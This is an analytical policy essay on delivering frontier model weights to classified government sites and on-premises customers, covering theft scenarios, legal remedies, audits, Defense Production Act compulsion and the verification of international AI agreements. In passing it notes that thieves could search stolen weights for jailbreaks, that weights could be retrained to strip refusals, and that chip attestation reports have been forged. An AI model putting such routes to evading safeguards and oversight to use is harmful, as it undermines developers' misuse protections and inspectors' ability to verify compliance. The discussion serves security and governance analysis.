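
The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but the code's duties apply to the underlying model. A developer that sells a model to the European public therefore still has duties for it, even if a defence ministry also has a copy. Versions trained only for a defence ministry, such as the ones Mistral is planning for France, are more likely to be exempt.

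### A theft from a classified laboratory

Suppose an administrator at a US nuclear weapons laboratory copies an unmodified frontier model to a drive and sells it to a foreign intelligence service. As at Los Alamos, the laboratory runs the model on its own isolated computer, and a contractor manages the site for the Department of Energy.

Only the laboratory has a good chance of catching the administrator, because the developer receives no logs and has no staff watching the machine. If the laboratory misses the theft, the first sign may come from an American spy abroad or from a foreign product whose answers closely resemble the model's. The CIA, for example, took almost a year to notice the theft of its hacking tools.

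If the laboratory's security staff instead notice a missing drive, they tell the Department of Energy. US law requires the department to tell the FBI immediately if secret information may have reached a foreign power. Neither the laboratory, the department nor the FBI has a published duty to tell the developer.

Secrecy could also prevent the security staff from telling the developer about the loss. The weights may not be legally secret, because a private company made them on an ordinary network, but the drive, the layout of the computer and the way the staff discovered the loss probably are. The FBI may also want everyone to keep quiet for months while it watches the suspect.

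An official with authority over the information could brief one of the developer's cleared employees, but that employee might be unable to pass it on to uncleared executives, engineers or insurers. Even a contract like Google's, which requires prompt notice, can't authorise an official to reveal secrets.

The delay matters because a developer that knows about a theft can limit the harm, even though it can't get the weights back. Someone with a stolen copy can search for jailbreaks in private, with unlimited attempts and a full view of the model's workings, and then use them against the public version. A developer that knew about the theft could test for such attacks, strengthen its classifiers or replace the model sooner. It could also warn other hosts that use the same equipment.

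The developer would bear most of the commercial loss, and the public would bear the harm from any misuse. The developer would have several ways to try to recover its loss, none of them very promising:

| Route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Sue the laboratory's contractor or the government for breach of contract | The contract may not include a duty to guard the weights, or may cap the damages |
| Sue the government for negligence | The law that allows such claims excludes the acts of independent contractors and officials' policy judgments |
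| Sue the thief for stealing a trade secret | The thief probably can't pay, and the developer must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret |
| Sue the foreign buyer | A foreign state has broad immunity and may ignore the judgment |
| Rely on a criminal prosecution | It punishes the thief but recovers little money |

The contract claim is the best of these, but secrecy could defeat it too. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, state secrets prevented the courts from judging an important defence. The Supreme Court granted relief to neither side, so a developer in the same position would not recover its loss.

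The public rules would add little. FedRAMP doesn't cover a contractor-run laboratory. SB 53 wouldn't require a report, because nobody has been hurt yet. The EU's code would probably require one if the developer had signed it and sold the same model in Europe, but the five-day reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the theft. If one cleared employee knows and can't tell anyone, it is unclear whether the company has learned of it. Reporting the theft to the AI Office might also break American secrecy law, and a US-based company would almost certainly obey that law over the code.

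### Ways to close the gaps

**Contract terms** are the quickest remedy because they need no new law. A developer could use them to ask for protections the federal cloud rules leave out, such as notice of a theft. Google, a large supplier, asks customers for some of these protections in its published terms.

The two sides could also plan for secrecy by agreeing in advance on a short message, such as "treat copy 3 as compromised", and getting the government's approval to send it without further details. Security officials might object that even this could alert the thief if it leaked. Officials could send it only to a few cleared people at the developer, but would then have to let those people order changes to the company's defences without explaining why.

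Contract terms are hard to enforce. A developer that can't monitor the machine won't know whether the host has broken them, and it may not want to sue its largest customer. A small developer may not get the host to agree to them at all.

**Joint audits** would help with the first of these problems. The government and the developer would each appoint cleared auditors, who would count the copies, read the access logs and try to take a dummy file out of the building. The CIA lost hacking tools from a network that had passed the agency's own accreditation, so there is a good case for inspectors who don't work for the host. About once a year, Anthropic already commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the procedures in its own policy. Extending this to a host's site would be a much bigger step, because the reviewers would need access to a secret building.

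Governments could reasonably worry that auditors would learn too much about their networks. Annual visits would miss a theft that happened between them, although checking the logs might reveal it later. The auditors would also have to be more independent than the firm that Microsoft paid to assess its digital escorts. Developers don't have much practice with independent checks. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors.

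Each side could easily name **an accountable official**. The host's official would sign for each copy, approve anyone's access to the weights and have a personal duty to report a loss. The US government already does something like this for encryption equipment and keys, with custodians who keep inventories and report missing items, and a custodian could easily be made responsible for a drive of weights too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could take the job for a developer, but few other companies had an obvious candidate when Stelling and colleagues scored them, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero.

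If the official is a junior officer with no budget and no power to refuse an urgent request, they can do little except take the blame. Officials also change posts every few years, and a successor may inherit copies that nobody recorded. The role is worth creating only if the official can stop a delivery or shut down an unsafe machine.

**Government liability** would address the incentive problem most directly. If the ministry in the earlier example had to pay for the developer's $500 million loss, it would have a strong reason to spend $2 million on the controls. Holding it liable also seems fair, because it controls the building and the staff.

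Governments would probably resist this. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said in June that AI companies have a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Michael was talking about models that companies release, but an official with that view is unlikely to offer taxpayer money to cover the loss of a stolen model. That loss is also hard to price, since a model's commercial value falls within months. In the US, a central fund pays many judgments against the government, so the cost might not come out of the budgets of the managers who neglected security.

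Full liability could make thefts harder to discover. A host that would owe $500 million for a theft has a strong reason not to look for one, and on a secret network nobody else can look. Most of this problem would be avoided if the government instead owed a smaller fixed payment, and only when it failed to report a theft promptly. The developer would still lose money on the theft, but would be more likely to hear about it in time to protect the public version of the model.

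## Whether government deliveries weaken the practice of keeping weights from customers

Since OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos in 2025, more customers, including private companies, have been able to get closed models on their own premises. The government deliveries probably explain little of this, because some developers were already selling on-premises copies and others face growing competition from open models. Customers still very rarely get readable weights of a leading closed model.

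### Three views of the deliveries

An obvious worry, though one with no prominent defender, is that each delivery makes the next harder to refuse. A developer that has never handed over its weights can tell every government that its policy forbids it. After one exception, it has to explain to the next government why it trusts that government less, which is awkward if the government is an ally. Later deliveries also take less work. OpenAI's engineers treated Los Alamos as a custom job, but they could reuse much of what they learned, and probably much of the contract, for a second customer.

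A more relaxed view is that classified sites are a narrow exception. A weapons laboratory has armed guards, vetted staff and data that it can't legally send elsewhere, and its owner, the government, is responsible for national defence. A bank can't claim all of that, so a developer can supply the laboratory and refuse the bank without contradicting itself. OpenAI has come closest to acting on this view, since it agreed to a cloud-only contract with the Pentagon after the Los Alamos delivery.

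The practice of keeping weights from customers may never have been strict. Cloud companies have run other companies' closed models on their own machines for years. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the software and machines that run Claude on Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic runs a separate service that customers buy through AWS. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud, which belongs to one of its main competitors.

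Cloud partners, however, are weak evidence for this view. They resell the model under contracts with the developer and would lose a lot of business if they let the weights leak. A customer has much less to lose. Sales of closed models to customers for use on their own machines are better evidence, and some of these sales predate the Los Alamos delivery.

### Commercial sales before and after Los Alamos

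| Date | Event | Intended customers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mistral offers to install its models, including closed ones, on customers' machines | Companies and governments |
| November 2024 | Palantir announces Claude on Amazon's cloud for secret data | US government |
| April 2025 | Google announces Gemini for customers' data centres | Companies and governments |
| May 2025 | OpenAI delivers o3 to Los Alamos | US government |
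| December 2025 | AWS launches AI Factories | Governments and regulated companies |
| December 2026 | Claude becomes available on AI Factories | Governments and regulated companies |

When Mistral released Mistral Large, a closed model that it ranked just behind OpenAI's GPT-4, it offered customers with sensitive work access to the weights. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, also offers private deployments. Sacra's *OpenAI becomes cloud neutral supplier* describes both companies as emphasising flexibility about where their models run. Neither company had the best model of its time, so these offers show that smaller developers would provide closed weights to win customers, but not that the leading developers would.

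Google, another leading developer, announced on-premises Gemini a month before o3 reached Los Alamos, which is also evidence against the idea that Los Alamos started the trend. OpenAI had announced the Los Alamos project in January, three months before Google's announcement, but Google had probably been planning its product for longer than that. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertised on-premises Gemini for the second half of 2025, with one licence fee per server.

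#### Claude in customers' data centres

Amazon's offer fits the precedent argument better. AWS (2025) launched AI Factories promising cloud hardware and AI services inside customers' own data centres, with governments among the intended customers from the start. A year later, Amazon used the same product to bring Claude to private companies. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), AWS meets security requirements that Anthropic set. Сизов (2026) reports in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that Amazon cites Nitro v7, its latest hardware for isolating customers' work, as one reason Anthropic allowed the move.

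Equipment that Amazon developed partly for governments helped put a closed model in commercial buildings. But Amazon was meeting a demand to keep data local that comes from banks and hospitals as well as ministries, and it might well have built the same equipment without any government customers.

Moving Claude on-premises also changes custody of the weights less than the term suggests. AWS runs the system, and Business Quarter reports that the installation stays connected to an AWS cloud region for management. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claude on-premises* that customers still depend on both AWS and Anthropic. As with Gemini on customers' hardware, the new risk comes mainly from the customer's control of the building. Anthropic seems more careful with Fable, its strongest generally available model. Wheatley reports that Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are on offer, but Fable only in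 a limited number of regions. A shortage of suitable chips could also explain that limit.

It is too early to judge how many companies will use the service. Wheatley says the Turkish bank Akbank already uses it, but Amazon lists Akbank among organisations "looking to bring Claude on-premises", along with Forlex and Brazil's state-controlled oil company, Petrobras. Amazon's wording is more likely to be right, because AWS estimates that an installation takes three to six months once the customer has prepared the site, according to Business Quarter. A customer that began in December 2026 would normally have to wait until spring.

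#### OpenAI's on-premises plans

OpenAI's position is less clear. Business Quarter and *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (Boero, 2026) both report that OpenAI's models will also be available through AI Factories. OpenAI summarised its expanded work with AWS on December 1 as cybersecurity models on Bedrock, customer credits and joint engineering support. It did not mention on-premises deployment, which so far has been reported only in the trade press.

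Nothing in OpenAI's announcement of its partnership with the computer maker Dell requires model weights to leave OpenAI's machines (OpenAI, 2026). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, will "connect with" the Dell system that stores a company's files, and the two companies will explore further connections. An agent can read files in the customer's building and send the relevant parts to a model elsewhere. Dell's technology chief, Ihab Tarazi, said in the announcement that the partnership would let companies deploy AI "where enterprise data already lives, within their premises", which could be misread as meaning that OpenAI will deliver weights.

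OpenAI's standard *Service terms* (2026) include a licence for material that customers install on their own systems. It covers code, data and "other works", which is broad enough to include weights. However, customers may use the material only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them, and they must delete it when the contract ends. A model that runs without OpenAI would not fit those limits, so a deal to deliver its weights would need its own contract. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the clause to June 2, 2026, two weeks after the Dell announcement, so OpenAI may have written it for Codex and similar tools.

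Developers are also working on ways to satisfy customers without moving the weights. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes a pilot that began in November, in which OpenAI's models process prompts on isolated hardware that OpenAI can't see into. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that uses cloud storage controlled by the customer to hold the records needed to detect misuse. More than 100 customers, some of them in the public sector, helped develop it.

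Companies that expected to stop withholding weights would have little reason to invest in these products. The products should reduce demand for weights from businesses whose main concern is privacy, but they are no use on a network without an outside connection. They also don't help a foreign government that wants its model to keep working after its access is cut off.

### Whether buyers cite earlier deliveries

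If deliveries of weights set precedents, buyers can be expected to cite them in negotiations. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a term one company accepts can become a demand on the next, but that dispute concerned restrictions on use, not delivery of weights. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. In January, he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

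No official or contract is known to have cited an earlier delivery of weights in this way. This is fairly weak evidence, because most of the contracts are secret and a negotiator can mention Los Alamos in conversation without writing it down.

The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI is more informative. Nine months after o3 arrived at Los Alamos, the Pentagon accepted terms that kept OpenAI's models in the cloud. It had an obvious precedent from the same developer but apparently didn't insist on the same arrangement. Perhaps it never wanted the models on its own hardware, since it already had secret cloud regions, and Los Alamos belongs to a different department. Even so, a strong precedent should have had some visible effect on the contract.

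### Open weights as a substitute

Open models give customers another way to run AI on their own machines. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would publish an open model, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, included running models on-premises among the needs it wanted to meet (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI says the resulting gpt-oss models are designed for infrastructure the customer controls. For these customers, OpenAI chose to publish a weaker model instead of delivering a stronger one privately.

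Gemini competes directly with open models for use on customers' own servers. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* advertises it alongside open models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.6.

Open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. The Pentagon probably faces a wider gap, because some of the strongest open models are Chinese and it is unlikely to trust those with classified work.

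A four-month gap between open and closed models could remove much of the demand for closed weights. A ministry that can download a nearly equal open model today has little reason to spend a year negotiating for a closed one and accept the supplier's conditions. Slow government approval has little effect on this choice, because an open model needs approval too.

The same gap could also remove much of the reason to withhold closed weights. If a spy steals a closed model on the day of its release and sells it, the buyer gains about four months on everyone who relies on open models. If the theft happens four months later, the buyer gets roughly what anyone can download. The developer may still lose trade secrets and some sales, but the public is hardly in more danger.

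Older models are fairly safe to deliver, but customers have little reason to ask for them, so the two effects largely cancel out. Customers most want the newest models, which developers have the most reason to keep. The gap between open and closed models can also be larger in a particular skill than it is on average. A defence ministry might want a closed model for such a skill, for example finding software vulnerabilities.

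Competition from open models can also push developers to sell on-premises. Сизов observes that companies increasingly run open models on their own hardware, and that AI Factories let Anthropic into data centres that would otherwise be closed to it. A developer that loses banks to Kimi has a reason to sell on-premises even without the example of Los Alamos, so competition explains the December 2026 offers at least as well as government precedent does.

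Gomes (2026) warns in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access can make AI less safe. If people have no supervised way to get a capable model, Gomes expects them to turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody can check what they do. The evidence includes a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools. The paper is about restrictions on open models, but the same reasoning would favour supplying closed models on monitored hardware.

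That evidence is decent for offices but weak for classified networks, where staff can't install whatever they like. A government that can't get closed weights will more likely run an open model officially. Its own staff can supervise that model, but no developer will monitor it for misuse.

### Whether the US government could compel a delivery

A developer's refusal is effective only if the government accepts it. Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act raised the possibility that it would not. According to the court order, he wanted to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. He did not ask for a copy of the weights, and he never carried out the threat.

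The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act defines materials broadly enough to include products and the technical information that goes with them, so model weights could plausibly qualify, though no court has decided the question.

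In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report who possessed the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. However, demanding a report is much easier to justify than demanding the model.

A developer's best defence may be in the Commerce Department's rules for these compulsory orders. A company may turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept orders up to the amount it sold.

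The Commerce Department wrote these rules with physical goods in mind, and lawyers could argue at length about what counts as an "amount" of weights. But a developer that has only sold access can say fairly convincingly that it doesn't supply weights. That argument is weaker if the developer has already delivered a copy to one laboratory when another agency orders one. This is the most concrete way one delivery could make the next harder to refuse, and it would apply even if nobody in the negotiations cared about precedent.

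Developers would still have other objections:

- A company can refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms.
- The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property, so the government might have to pay for forcing a company to disclose them. For a frontier model, the bill could be enormous.
- An order to train a new model without refusals would go beyond delivering an existing product, and a developer could challenge it as compelled speech.

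Forcing Anthropic to hand over readable weights would also have gained the Pentagon little in February, because Claude was already running on its networks and Anthropic could not switch it off. Readable weights would mainly have let the department retrain the model to remove refusals. The government would have much more reason to order a delivery in a future dispute over a model that exists only on the developer's own machines.

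### The cost to verifying AI agreements

Countries may one day agree to limit dangerous AI, and each would want to check that the others comply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how they could do this. They note that many possible agreements would require monitoring every copy of a deployed model. One approach they consider promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watch that data centre closely. (Thiergart also leads the group behind the SL5 standard.)

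This approach needs a complete list of the sites that hold the weights, inspectors who can see what happens at each one, and confidence that no copy has left. A delivery to a classified site makes all of these harder. The government may not admit that the site has a copy. Even if it does, it is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into a nuclear weapons laboratory to monitor a computer used for warhead work. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will be the ones trying to cheat, so inspectors would most want to include those states' secret facilities.

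Retraining also creates a problem for countries that want to test each other's models, because they have to confirm that the model they test is the one in use. A customer with readable weights can change them after delivery, and a test of the developer's original would then no longer apply to the customer's version.

How much this matters depends on what the agreement limits:

| Agreement | Effect of a copy at a classified site |
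|---|---|
| Limit on the size of new training runs | Small, because running an existing model is allowed; inspectors would still need to account for the site's chips |
| Safety conditions on every running copy of a model | Large, because inspectors can't see how the site uses the model |
| Withdrawal of a model that proves dangerous | Large, because nobody outside can confirm that the site deleted it |

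An air gap makes the limit on training slightly easier to enforce. Scher and Thiergart worry that many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could secretly train a large model together over a network. A site with no outside connection can't take part, though inspectors would have to confirm that it has none.

Deliveries abroad also make it harder for the US to regulate frontier AI alone. Scher and Thiergart point out that an international agreement might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if the US kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security for weights. Washington could then act by itself. Once German or Singaporean hosts hold usable copies, Washington needs their cooperation too.

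Technology could reduce some of these problems. A copy that stops working without regular contact with its developer, like Google's connected Gemini, is much easier to count than one on an isolated network. Gomes also proposes chips that report what they are running and an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. These reports would have to be hard to forge even for a government with physical control of the chips, and researchers have already forged reports from current chips.

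For now, open models limit the value of any scheme that relies on confining weights. If anyone can download an equivalent model four months later, keeping the closed one in a few data centres delays wider access to that capability by only four months. An agreement to confine weights would also have to restrict open publication, and each private delivery would then matter much more.

### Evidence that would favour each view

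A negotiating record showing that a developer gave way after a buyer cited an earlier delivery would be strong evidence for the precedent argument. A compulsory order under the Defense Production Act that relied on past sales would be even stronger. More on-premises products would not be enough, since competition from open models could also explain them. Better evidence would be OpenAI delivering readable weights of a current model to a second government and then to a company, particularly one that could have used a cloud.

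If classified sites are a narrow exception, leading developers can be expected to keep refusing readable weights to everyone else, even when a large customer offers a lot of money. A public refusal to an allied ministry or a major bank would be good evidence that this limit holds under pressure. So would a decision by OpenAI to supply no laboratory beyond Los Alamos while others keep asking for copies.

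Old contracts could settle much of the question of whether the practice was ever strict. Mistral's 2024 offer is evidence that it was not strict among smaller developers. A contract from before 2025 in which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gave an ordinary customer a readable copy of its best model would be evidence of the same for the leading developers. If lawsuits and disclosures over the next few years show that only cloud partners received weights, the leading developers probably did keep them from customers until governments asked for them.
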